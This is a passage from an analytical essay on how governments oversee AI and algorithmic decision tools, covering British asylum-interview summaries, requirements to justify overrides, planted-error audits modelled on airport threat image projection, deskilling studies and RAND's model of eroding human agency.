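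The existing evidence gives some support to both sides. Albright cites a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which an algorithm that made bail decisions could have cut the jail population by 42% with no rise in crime. If so, judges were jailing many people who were no danger, and an agency might want fewer departures. But the judges had never received the algorithm's advice, so the simulation did not test what happens when judges see advice and reject it. The algorithm was also much more sophisticated than a checklist like Kentucky's.

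Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on judges and risk tools. They find that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is limited evidence on when overriding them makes decisions better or worse. Progress has been slow since Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, complained of "virtually no evidence" on how the tools affected jail numbers, crime or racial disparities.

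Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that a departure can improve a decision when the judge knows something the tool does not, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, but adds only noise when she is reacting to something that should not matter, such as her own tiredness. The tools leave plenty of room for improvement. In a review covered by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, six American pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73% on the measure that gave RisCanvi about 68%, where a coin toss scores 50%.

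Judges' departures contain a good deal of noise. Albright cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to go along with those that were too low for violent offences. Like the Allegheny workers, they seem to have corrected errors in one direction better than in the other.

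Having to write a reason should stop some unjustified departures from the AI's advice. Few judges would write that they departed from it because of a murder on last night's news. But the requirement could also stop a sound departure by someone who has noticed a real problem and can't easily put it into words. An experienced official may be uneasy about a claim because of how the claimant sounded on the phone. A demand for reasons will discourage her from acting on that unease, whether she is right or simply dislikes the claimant's accent.

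### Reasons for both choices

An agency could remove the asymmetry by asking Brandt to justify every decision, including those that follow the AI. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, so it makes little sense to hold officials accountable only when they disagree with the AI.

The table compares four versions of the rule for an agency with 100,000 claims a year, if officials continue to reject 1% of recommendations.

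| Rule | Time to reject | Average time to accept | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute reason for rejections only | 5 minutes | None | 83 |
| The same, plus a random 5% of acceptances | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | 496 |
| Five-minute reason for every decision | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8,333 |
| Twenty-second reason for every decision | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 556 |

Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances takes much less time than asking for them every time, but it hardly changes Brandt's incentives, because rejecting a recommendation would still take her 20 times as long, on average, as accepting one. The agency could sample more acceptances, but officials accept nearly everything, so any rule that makes accepting take as long as a five-minute rejection will need about 8,300 hours of work, or five full-time staff. To treat both choices equally without using that much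 staff time, the agency would have to ask for very little in either case.

If Brandt had to give reasons for only a sample of the recommendations she accepted, and saw each request only after accepting, she could not predict which claims would need a reason. Writing the reason might make her notice a mistake, and the form should let her change her decision. Her reasons would also give the agency some material for auditing agreements with the AI, though they would not show what she would have decided alone.

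Even if both choices take the same time to type, accepting a refusal is still a little easier than rejecting it, because Brandt can copy the software's reason instead of finding her own. The form could ask her to name the strongest evidence against her decision, whichever way she decides. If she accepted Keller's refusal, that would be the physiotherapist's report, which the software ignored. She would have to look through the file to find it, and the 20 seconds in the table cover only the typing.

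An agency could instead require reasons based on the outcome, whatever the software recommended. If Brandt had to write a reason for every refusal, overruling the software to pay Keller would take less work than agreeing to refuse him. The same text could go into the letter telling the claimant which facts the agency relied on, so an agency that already writes those letters by hand would have little extra work. But a tired official would have an incentive to pay doubtful claims.

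Kentucky and Allegheny County also made one outcome harder to choose than the other. Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for requiring bail money from a lower-risk defendant, and Allegheny's workers needed approval to leave a high-scoring family alone. Each rule discouraged the mistake its designers presumably feared most. An agency can reasonably do the same if it has decided which mistake is worse. It has less justification if officials must do extra work to disagree with the AI only because the supplier designed the form that way.

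Someone also has to read the reasons. If a supervisor spent ten minutes on each of the 1,000 rejections in the example, the reading would take about 170 hours a year. Brandt might find the review intimidating, but it could also protect her. If she overruled the software with a supervisor's approval and turned out to be wrong, she would share the blame with the supervisor, much as Kentucky's judges could share it with the legislature. For that to happen, the supervisor would have to be willing to approve departures, which some managers in the Polish job centres were not.

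## AI summaries in British asylum decisions and the case for speed

A duty to justify departing from the software's recommendation has no effect when the software makes none. Britain's Home Office uses two tools in asylum claims, neither of which recommends granting or refusing a claim. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Asylum Policy Search answers officials' questions about the claimant's country by finding and summarising passages in the department's reports. Both are meant to save time, which matters because people wait months to learn whether they can stay.

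### The 2024 trials

An official interviews the claimant for about two hours, which can produce a transcript of 50 pages or more. To decide the claim, the official reviews the transcript, looks up conditions in the claimant's country and writes her decision. The summary is meant to remind her what the case is about. She can use the search tool when preparing for the interview and when writing the decision.

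The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports small trials of both tools.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| When | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
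| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Would keep using it | 65% of 26 who answered | 54% of 39 who answered |

The 23 minutes amounted to a 32% saving, so officials must have spent about 49 minutes on a transcript with a summary and 72 without one. An official with a summary might read the whole transcript once instead of twice, or read only the parts that the summary made her think were important. The evaluation does not distinguish between these, although in the second case some of the evidence goes unread. Officials also logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available.

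Users had mixed opinions. Of the 26 who answered the survey on summaries, 77% said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Ministers and critics have both quoted the finding that 23%, or six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some officials complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the trial simple.

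### What the trials did not measure

Technical specialists read every summary before the officials saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete. Because the officials saw only summaries the specialists had approved, the trial could not show what they would have done with a bad one. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time.

The evidence on the quality of decisions is weak. The Home Office checked some decisions from each group, found that similar proportions passed, and concluded that the tools had made decisions neither better nor worse. But it did not publish the proportions or the number of decisions it checked, and a sample of a few dozen could easily miss a real difference. The checkers blamed none of the failed decisions on the summary tool, but to trace a mistake to something the summary left out, they would have had to compare the summary with the transcript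 as well as read the decision.

The checks relied on Calibre, the department's system for scoring casework, and its figures have since come into question. In *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), staff of Britain's independent inspector of borders and immigration calculated from Calibre that 54% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers are also supposed to check the work of the specialists who do the scoring, and only 38% of their checks on decisions were satisfactory. These figures are from after most of the trials, so they do not prove that Calibre was just as unreliable in 2024.

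None of the officials the evaluators interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision, but they would have said the same if one had influenced them without their noticing.

### How a summary steers a decision

Suppose Dawit, an asylum claimant from Ethiopia, tells his interviewer that police arrested him in 2011, but later says 2019. When the interviewer asks about this, he explains that it was 2011 in the Ethiopian calendar, which is seven to eight years behind the Western one. The AI summary reads, "The claimant gave two dates for his arrest, 2011 and 2019." This is true, but it leaves out his explanation, so the official deciding whether to believe Dawit thinks he can't remember what year police arrested him.

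If the summary had invented an arrest, she could have searched the transcript for it and found nothing. She can't search for an omission, because she doesn't know what is missing, so she has to read everything. Even then, she may reach Dawit's explanation already thinking of it as an excuse. A judge-first rule would prevent this but would use up the time the summary saves.

The same can happen with country information. A report might find that most people can return to a region safely, but that known members of an opposition party cannot. If the search tool's answer leaves out the exception, the official may refuse a party member's claim without knowing that the exception exists. The Home Office says it designed the tool so that officials must still open the full report, which would help if they read beyond the passage they expected to find.

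An ordinary search engine would show the official the original wording. According to EIN, an immigration law information service, lawyers who examined the two tools for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group stressed that both instead "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider".

How much an omission matters depends partly on whether the decision-maker conducted the interview. In Tuckett's survey of 252 decision-makers in summer 2025, 73% said they often or always used an "interview-decide" model, in which the official who interviews the claimant also decides the claim. Dawit's interviewer might remember the conversation about calendars, but an official who took over his case would have only the documents. An official new to the job might also know little about what summaries tend to miss.

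An appeal should catch some of these mistakes, because Dawit's lawyer can point to the right page. But the judge may start from a summary too. *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, an Eastern Eye article, reports that immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence and list the disputed issues. They are instructed not to use it for analysis, but choosing what belongs in a summary involves some analysis. Two AI summaries of the same transcript could also leave out the same line.

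### After the rollout

All the asylum offices had the search tool by July 2025. Tuckett's survey closed a few weeks later, and its results were less encouraging than the trial's. Of the 137 officials who gave an opinion on whether the AI tools they had used made them more productive, 55 agreed and 38 disagreed. Most were probably judging the search tool, since only six of the 252 had used the summaries. Inspectors also found that some officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents.

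The summary tool followed on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). By then, specialists no longer checked every summary. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate in the department's samples was higher than in the trial.

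Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 summaries failed one set of checks. That is 22%, more than double the 9% in the trial. If the 203 were a random sample, chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap. But the Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so they may have applied a stricter standard than the specialists did in 2024. It is also unclear how many of the failures could have changed a decision, as a missing arrest might, and how many were minor, such as a misspelt village.

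Norris's main answer is that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, whatever the summary contains. Quality checks cover whether the official considered every document, and staff can report errors to a dedicated inbox. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nobody requires officials to compare the AI's text with its source, so the quality of oversight depends on the individual. The two accounts are compatible, because an official can read all the evidence, as the rule requires, without checking the summary against it line by line.

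If officials read everything, most bad summaries should do limited harm. But the Home Office also expects the tool to save time on transcripts, and it has not published evidence on how carefully officials now read them. Although its approach meets the definition of a human in the loop, whether the official forms her own judgement depends on how she uses the transcript.

Claimants can't help find the errors, because officials do not tell them that AI is involved. Illingworth points out that a claimant may correct the interview record but never sees the summary. Dawit would probably have noticed the missing calendar at once. Sending him the summary with the interview record would take little effort, although the department would have to allow him time to reply.

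The public also has little information about the tools. Neither appears in the government's register of algorithms, and Alsherif and Deen say the department has published no equality or data protection assessment for them. Cloisters' *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* reports that the legal opinion concluded that some current uses are probably unlawful, including those where claimants are not told that AI is being used. A campaign group commissioned the opinion from three barristers, and it does not bind the courts. The Home Office has since said that trained staff make the decisions and that it will publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

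### The argument for speed

Slow decisions hurt people too. At the end of 2024, 90,686 asylum cases were waiting for a first decision, and most claimants waited at least six months, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. Someone with a good claim spends those months not knowing whether the government will send them back, perhaps with a family still in danger at home. Any safeguard that adds 20 minutes to each claim also makes everyone further back in the queue wait longer, and studies of individual decisions don't measure that delay.

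The human judgement that safeguards protect may also not be very good. Tuckett found that the Home Office had recruited decision-makers in a hurry without testing them for the skills they needed. Those who left had typically stayed about 11 months, and 44% of the officials in his survey had received no mentoring. EIN reports that an audit by the UN refugee agency found interview techniques varied widely. Two people with the same story could get different decisions because they met different officials. Even without an AI summary, a tired recruit reading a 50-page transcript may well miss the line about the Ethiopian calendar. A good search tool would at least give every official the same country information.

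Careful review also takes time away from other cases. Suppose 80 claims out of 100 are easy and 20 are hard. If a summary saves 20 minutes on each easy claim, officials gain 80 extra minutes for each hard one. If every claim must get the same full review, officials spend that time confirming decisions that nobody doubts. Tuckett's evidence suggests that hard cases need the extra time, since complexity was the only cause of suspended interviews consistently identifiable in the monthly data.

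I find this last point persuasive as arithmetic, but it depends on managers giving the minutes to the hard cases.

In July 2025 the Home Office raised its productivity targets without a matching change on quality, and 84% of the officials in Tuckett's survey thought senior managers cared mainly about quantity. Officials will therefore probably spend the saved time deciding more claims.

Summaries also cannot remove all the variation between officials. If an interviewer never asked Dawit about the two dates, the transcript contains no explanation for the software to include. The AI's output also varies. Illingworth reconstructed the tool's unpublished prompt and ran it a hundred times to show how, though the real prompt may behave differently.

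The Home Office had already shown that it could decide cases faster without the summary tool. The number of cases waiting for a first decision fell from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025. Tuckett concluded that this progress had harmed quality and staff. New appeals rose from about 8,000 in 2022–23 to over 29,000 in 2023–24. More decisions lead to more appeals even if their quality stays the same, so the rise does not prove that decisions got worse. But many claimants were now waiting for an appeal instead of a first decision.

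### The United Arab Emirates' plan

If human review is the slow part and the software is usually right, a government could remove the review. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking an application, deciding it and issuing a permit. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying the change is for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers and senior officials partly on how quickly they adopt it.

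Later announcements gave people a larger role. By August, the slogan was "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The strategy that the cabinet approved in November refers to models "supported by" agentic AI, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, a technology executive at a finance company says he thinks trust and accountability still limit fully autonomous decisions in complex areas, but he calls 50% achievable if it includes services that AI only assists. Britain's asylum system would already count under that looser definition.

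The strategy also aims to at least halve the time government operations take and to improve the quality and accuracy of their outputs by 90%. The second target is hard to interpret. If 80% of decisions are right today, they cannot become 90% more accurate, so the government may mean cutting errors by 90%, in this case from 20% of decisions to 2%. To show that it had met that target, it would first have to measure how many decisions are wrong now.

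Ministers in the UAE will get AI advice as well. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes a system of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws and give ministers a final recommendation on each subject. The system will also connect new proposals to past cabinet decisions, and the precedents it chooses could steer a minister much as a summary steers an asylum official.

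Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former senior UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the April plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, rather than the one person harmed by a caseworker's mistake. Errors also become hard to trace when each automated step builds on the last. The person affected has to prove the machine wrong, which is hardest for people with little time, money or legal help. They cite Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses' assessments of home care and some disabled people lost 20% to 50% of their care hours until courts intervened.

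These examples show what can happen when people cannot effectively challenge an automated decision. They are weaker evidence of how often modern AI agents would be wrong, because the older systems worked differently. A mistake shared across cases is also easier to correct once someone finds it, since one repair fixes every case.

### What the saved time is worth

If an asylum agency handles 10,000 cases a year and AI summaries save 20 minutes on each, the agency saves 3,333 hours, or the work of about two full-time staff. Suppose it then requires officials to read the whole transcript before the summary in 20% of cases. If those 2,000 cases save no time, the agency loses 667 of the hours and keeps 2,667. This safeguard would take less staff time than a second opinion on every claim. It could also show how often summaries leave out something important, if officials noted the main facts before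 seeing the summary.

But 2,667 hours is only the time saved on reading. The table adds some other costs, again with invented figures.

| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes saved on 10,000 cases | +3,333 |
| Full reading first in 2,000 cases | −667 |
| Specialists check 500 summaries for 10 minutes each | −83 |
| Officials correct 50 wrong decisions at 4 hours each | −200 |
| 100 extra appeals at 10 hours each | −1,000 |
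| **Left** | **1,383** |

Appeals are the most uncertain item in the sum. They should be counted only if the summaries cause wrong refusals that officials would not otherwise have made. If the summaries prevent wrong refusals, the appeals avoided are a saving. At 10 hours each, 267 extra appeals, or fewer than three for every 100 cases, would cancel out the 2,667 hours saved. The trials were probably too small to detect a change of that size.

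Housing costs can matter much more than staff time. Appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN. If housing a claimant costs £50 a night, an extra appeal of that length adds £17,500. If an hour of staff time costs £30, the 2,667 hours saved are worth £80,000, which is less than the cost of housing claimants through five extra appeals. But if the tool shortened every claimant's wait by a single day, the agency would save £500,000 on housing, enough to cover about 29 such appeals. An agency that counts only reading time could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the tool's savings.

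Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that the British tools are probably adding to costs. This is possible, but the published figures cannot confirm it or rule it out. The Home Office's evaluation said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. London Business News' *UK asylum bedlam* reports that 42% of people who challenge a refusal win their appeal and that the Home Office withdraws its refusal in another 22% of cases. These figures do not separate claims in which officials used AI from the rest.

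Appeals also reveal only some of the mistakes. A claimant the agency wrongly accepts has no reason to appeal. A Home Office team checked 47 decisions to grant asylum in 2025 and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. Some people the agency wrongly refuses never appeal either. If the agency sends one of them back to the police who arrested him, his case adds no hours to the table, and the agency's records still show that the summary saved 20 minutes.

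## Proving that oversight works before and during use

An agency can measure the time its software saves from the first day, but it has to run a test to learn whether its officials catch the software's mistakes. Governments have mostly required human oversight without requiring such a test. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, and found none that made agencies test people and software together before using the software on the public.

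### Green's argument against human oversight

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green first objects that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. They often follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

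Green also explains why oversight is hard. An agency usually buys software because it predicts better than its officials do, then asks the same officials to find the predictions it got wrong, which is harder than making predictions themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

Green's second objection is that requiring oversight makes a bad tool look safe and shifts the blame for its failures to the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose it were more responsible than the officers. He argues that if a tool needs constant overrides, the agency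 should fix it or stop using it.

The first objection is a little too strong. Green himself cites the Allegheny County call workers, who overrode many faulty scores. Much of his other evidence comes from experiments with members of the public, and all of it predates today's chatbots. He also accepts that advice can make people more accurate even when they use it badly, as the food-stamp caseworkers in Los Angeles later did. His evidence still justifies presuming that oversight fails until someone shows that it works, and he bases his alternative on that presumption.

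### Evidence first, then public approval

Green calls his alternative institutional oversight, meaning control over whether and how an agency uses a system. In the first of its two stages, the agency would justify the tool in writing. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the agency would have to show how trustworthy the tool is and how much discretion the decision needs.

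A trustworthy tool could largely decide simple claims by itself. Martin Keller's mobility claim needs more discretion, so an official would decide it without the software unless careful testing showed that the software helped.

Green suggests testing oversight first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with officials. Testing the software alone would not be enough, because bad AI predictions tend to make human experts perform worse, as *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports. The tests also need to measure how well officials perform rather than rely on their own accounts. Morey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster.

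Before Laura Brandt's agency bought its software, it needed 20 officials to read every file. In a trial, each of them could decide 40 closed claims, half with the software and half without. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take 267 hours. If the trial used 100 different claims, two specialists would need another 67 hours between them to establish the right answers. The agency could then estimate the difference in accuracy with and without the software to within about five or six percentage points, or less precisely if officials differed a lot from one another. It would detect a large benefit or harm but probably miss a small one.

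In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Departments must publish a report on how they will use the technology, which the council discusses at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it addressed them in the final version.

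### Delay, capacity and officials' own mistakes

That American procedure can be very slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how changing one number, the national limit on fine-particle air pollution, recently took three years and required the government to process 700,000 comments. A national pollution limit affects far more people than one office's software, so most approvals should be quicker. But even a six-month wait would lose Brandt's agency nearly 16,000 hours of saved reading, about a year's work for nine people. That is a real loss only if the software's decisions are good, which the agency can't know until it has done the test.

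Caputo also reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 were "high-impact". Running a trial like the one above for each of the 445 would take about 86 people a year. A national government can provide that many people, but a small agency may have nobody who knows how to design a trial.

Caputo proposes a lighter system, in which courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. One evaluation could then support many decisions, but this works better for the software than for the officials who review its output. A tool's accuracy may be similar in two offices with similar claims, but officials who have 20 minutes per file will catch different mistakes from officials who have one minute, so each office would still have to test its own reviewers.

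I expect officials to object that Green is unfair to new tools, since he requires evidence that they work but doesn't require it of existing human decisions. Suppose unaided officials get 70% of claims right and officials with the software get 78%, although they miss most of its errors. Rejecting the software because of those missed errors would leave more claimants with wrong decisions. Green replies in part that an agency can reject a tool and still reform its work in other ways. The trial should therefore always include unaided officials, as the one above does, and poor results should count against them too.

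Public approval could also create the false comfort that Green wants to remove. The agency writes its own justification and wants it approved. If councillors approve a plan based on a poor trial, managers can later point to the vote, just as Detroit's police chief pointed to his officers.

### Why the override rate misleads

Once the software is in use, the override rate is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and officials override 50. The table shows three possible outcomes.

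| Overrides that corrected an error | Errors missed | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The override rate is 5% in every row. With no review, 50 decisions would be wrong, so these officials help only if more than half of their overrides are right. Some of the guidance Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing. An agency worried about this could set a target for overrides, but officials could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

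The override rate still has some uses. Green suggests comparing overrides by race, and a sudden drop after a new productivity target would be worth investigating.

Review speed is also easy to record, but it shows only which officials decided too quickly to have read the file. Time stamps under a judge-first rule have the same limit.

A random audit gives better evidence. A specialist takes a sample of closed claims and decides each one again without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This can find the software's real errors, including kinds that nobody expected. But it is a slow way to find out whether officials catch them. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a specialist has to read about 800 files to find 40 errors, which takes about 267 hours.

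### Planting errors on purpose

A planted-error test supplies the 40 errors directly. The tester copies closed claims with established answers, changes the names, attaches a convincing but wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the officials' ordinary work. Staff should know that the agency does this, but not which claims are planted. Using copies means no real claimant receives a refusal because of a test.

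Suppose officials catch 10 of the 40 planted errors, or 25%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Planting 160 errors would narrow it to between 19% and 32% if the catch rate stayed the same.

Combined with the override rate, even the rough figure would show the agency that its reviewers are probably making decisions worse. If officials also catch 25% of real errors, they correct 12 or 13 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the example. The other 37 or 38 of their 50 overrides must have replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions. About 75 decisions in 1,000 are therefore wrong, compared with 50 if the officials had accepted every recommendation. At the top of the interval, where officials catch 40%, the total is still 60.

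This calculation uses an audit's count of wrong recommendations and assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Beck and colleagues found that people catch swapped digits far more often than mistakes about the rules, so an agency could get almost any score by planting easy or difficult errors. The planted errors should therefore copy those that audits have found, in roughly the same proportions. The tester should also include claims with recommendations known to be right, or an official could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation.

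### Fake weapons in airport luggage

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the screen shows at once that the weapon was fake, and she checks the bag again without it. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score too low.

The best evidence that the scores predict performance on real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests.

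The scores also overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the fake ones. Some projected images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot. Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images too often. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A benefits office would probably have to replace its planted claims faster, because officials talk to each other and would remember an odd one.

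The airport study also shows how many tests a fair score requires. About 100 fake weapon images per screener were enough for a rough comparison between groups. To judge individuals, such as when deciding who needs retraining, the airport needed over 200 per screener on average. Each of its screeners saw around 345 every six months because the system added a fake weapon to nearly 3% of bags. Few government offices could plant that many false recommendations for each official, so most should use the results to judge their procedures rather than to punish individual officials.

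Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. If Brandt's software were wrong on one claim in 1,000, she would see an error about every 17 hours. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer.

Testing officials with planted errors once a year is unlikely to be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, found that participants checked more carefully after noticing a failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. The agency should therefore spread the planted errors through the year and tell officials soon afterwards which ones they missed.

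### Whether officials could still manage alone

Good scores this year do not guarantee that officials will be able to catch errors in five years. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says his research found that people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported their own thinking. He says this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the tool later gave wrong guidance. The article gives no sample size or effect size, so it is hard to say how serious the problem is.

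*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a larger set of experiments, which tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the second experiment, one group solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and then lost it without warning. On the last three problems, they got 71% right, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. The decline was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers, who got 65% right, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.

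A fifteen-minute fractions exercise, with no reward for correct answers, is weak evidence about an official with ten years' experience. It may show only that people who skip the practice don't get its benefits. Managers can easily overlook this loss because the work looks fine while the AI is running. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, found that people's results with AI overstated what they could do afterwards without it.

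Evidence from professionals is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who carry out colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of about a fifth. But the study was not randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

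A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one sizeable growth in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did better while using AI, and their results afterwards were not significantly different from their starting level. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and some doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

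The software in Norway marked possible growths while the doctor kept looking. Brandt's software gives her the answer, and she has stopped reading most files, so her skills are probably at greater risk. The agency could check whether officials are losing their skills by having them decide a random 1% of claims without the software. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 claims would take 333 hours a year and give the officials some practice.

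### RAND's model of eroding agency

Individual skill is of little use if the agency's procedures no longer give people enough power to decide. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, offers a way to track that power using "decisive coalitions", groups that can settle a decision if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. The model tracks how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

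The hybrid confirmation tree is a simple example. If three officials vote on a claim, any two of them form a minimal coalition. In the tree, an AI replaces one of the officials, and it needs the agreement of at least one of the other two to decide a claim. If the agency later replaces a second official with another AI system, the two systems can settle claims without the remaining official, even though each change replaced only one person.

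Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider a minimum level of human participation in fields such as democratic government and the military. A rule that every group able to settle a decision must include a person would allow the tree and forbid the version with two AI systems. Someone would have to check compliance over several years, because each change may not look alarming on its own.

In the model, people can lose power in three ways. An organisation can remove them from decisions, give AI systems a vote, or let AI shape which options reach them. The asylum summaries come close to the third, since they influence which facts an official notices. The process ends with a single minimal coalition deciding everything.

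Applying the model only to the written rules would leave out much of what is wrong in Brandt's office. Those rules make her a decisive coalition by herself, because she can reject any recommendation. The model shows whether her judgement could change the outcome, but a planted-error test is needed to show whether she is actually forming a judgement.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend measuring whether an organisation could return to human decisions. Brandt's agency would do badly because it now needs only one full-time official. Without the software, that official could read about 5,000 files a year, or 5% of the claims the agency receives, so the agency would have to recruit and train 19 more officials to go back. Deciding 1% of claims by hand would preserve some expertise but would not replace the missing staff. The agency could at least keep a list of former officials and switch the software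 off for a day each year to see how many claims it could still decide correctly.

### Who runs the checks and what they cost

The table gives rough costs for an agency with 100,000 claims a year, assuming a specialist needs an hour to prepare each planted error.

| Check | Hours | Who should run it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial before use | 330, once | A central testing unit or outside researchers |
| Random audit of 500 claims | 170 a year | Auditors who had no part in the decisions |
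| Override rates and review speed | 40 a year | The agency's own analysts |
| 200 planted errors | 200 a year | A body independent of the managers and the supplier |
| 1% of claims decided unaided | 330 a year | The agency's managers |

The yearly checks take about 740 hours, less than half of one full-time job. The software saves the agency over 31,000 hours a year, so the checks use a little over 2% of the time saved. The trial would need repeating after any major change to the software or to the time officials have for each claim. Public approval would take fewer staff hours than the trial, but could take months.

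British airport security offers a possible model for planting errors. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that national rules provide for fake images in cabin baggage screening, and that an outside contractor creates and manages them. QinetiQ is that contractor. A national audit office could do the same job for several agencies that make benefits or asylum decisions, although it would need specialists in each field to write believable errors.

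Independent testing matters because managers who run their own test have a good reason to choose easy errors or put the test off until next year, since a bad result can require more staff time. If Brandt's agency found that its officials caught only a quarter of the errors, it would have to give them more time, and fully reading just a fifth of the claims would take 6,700 hours a year.
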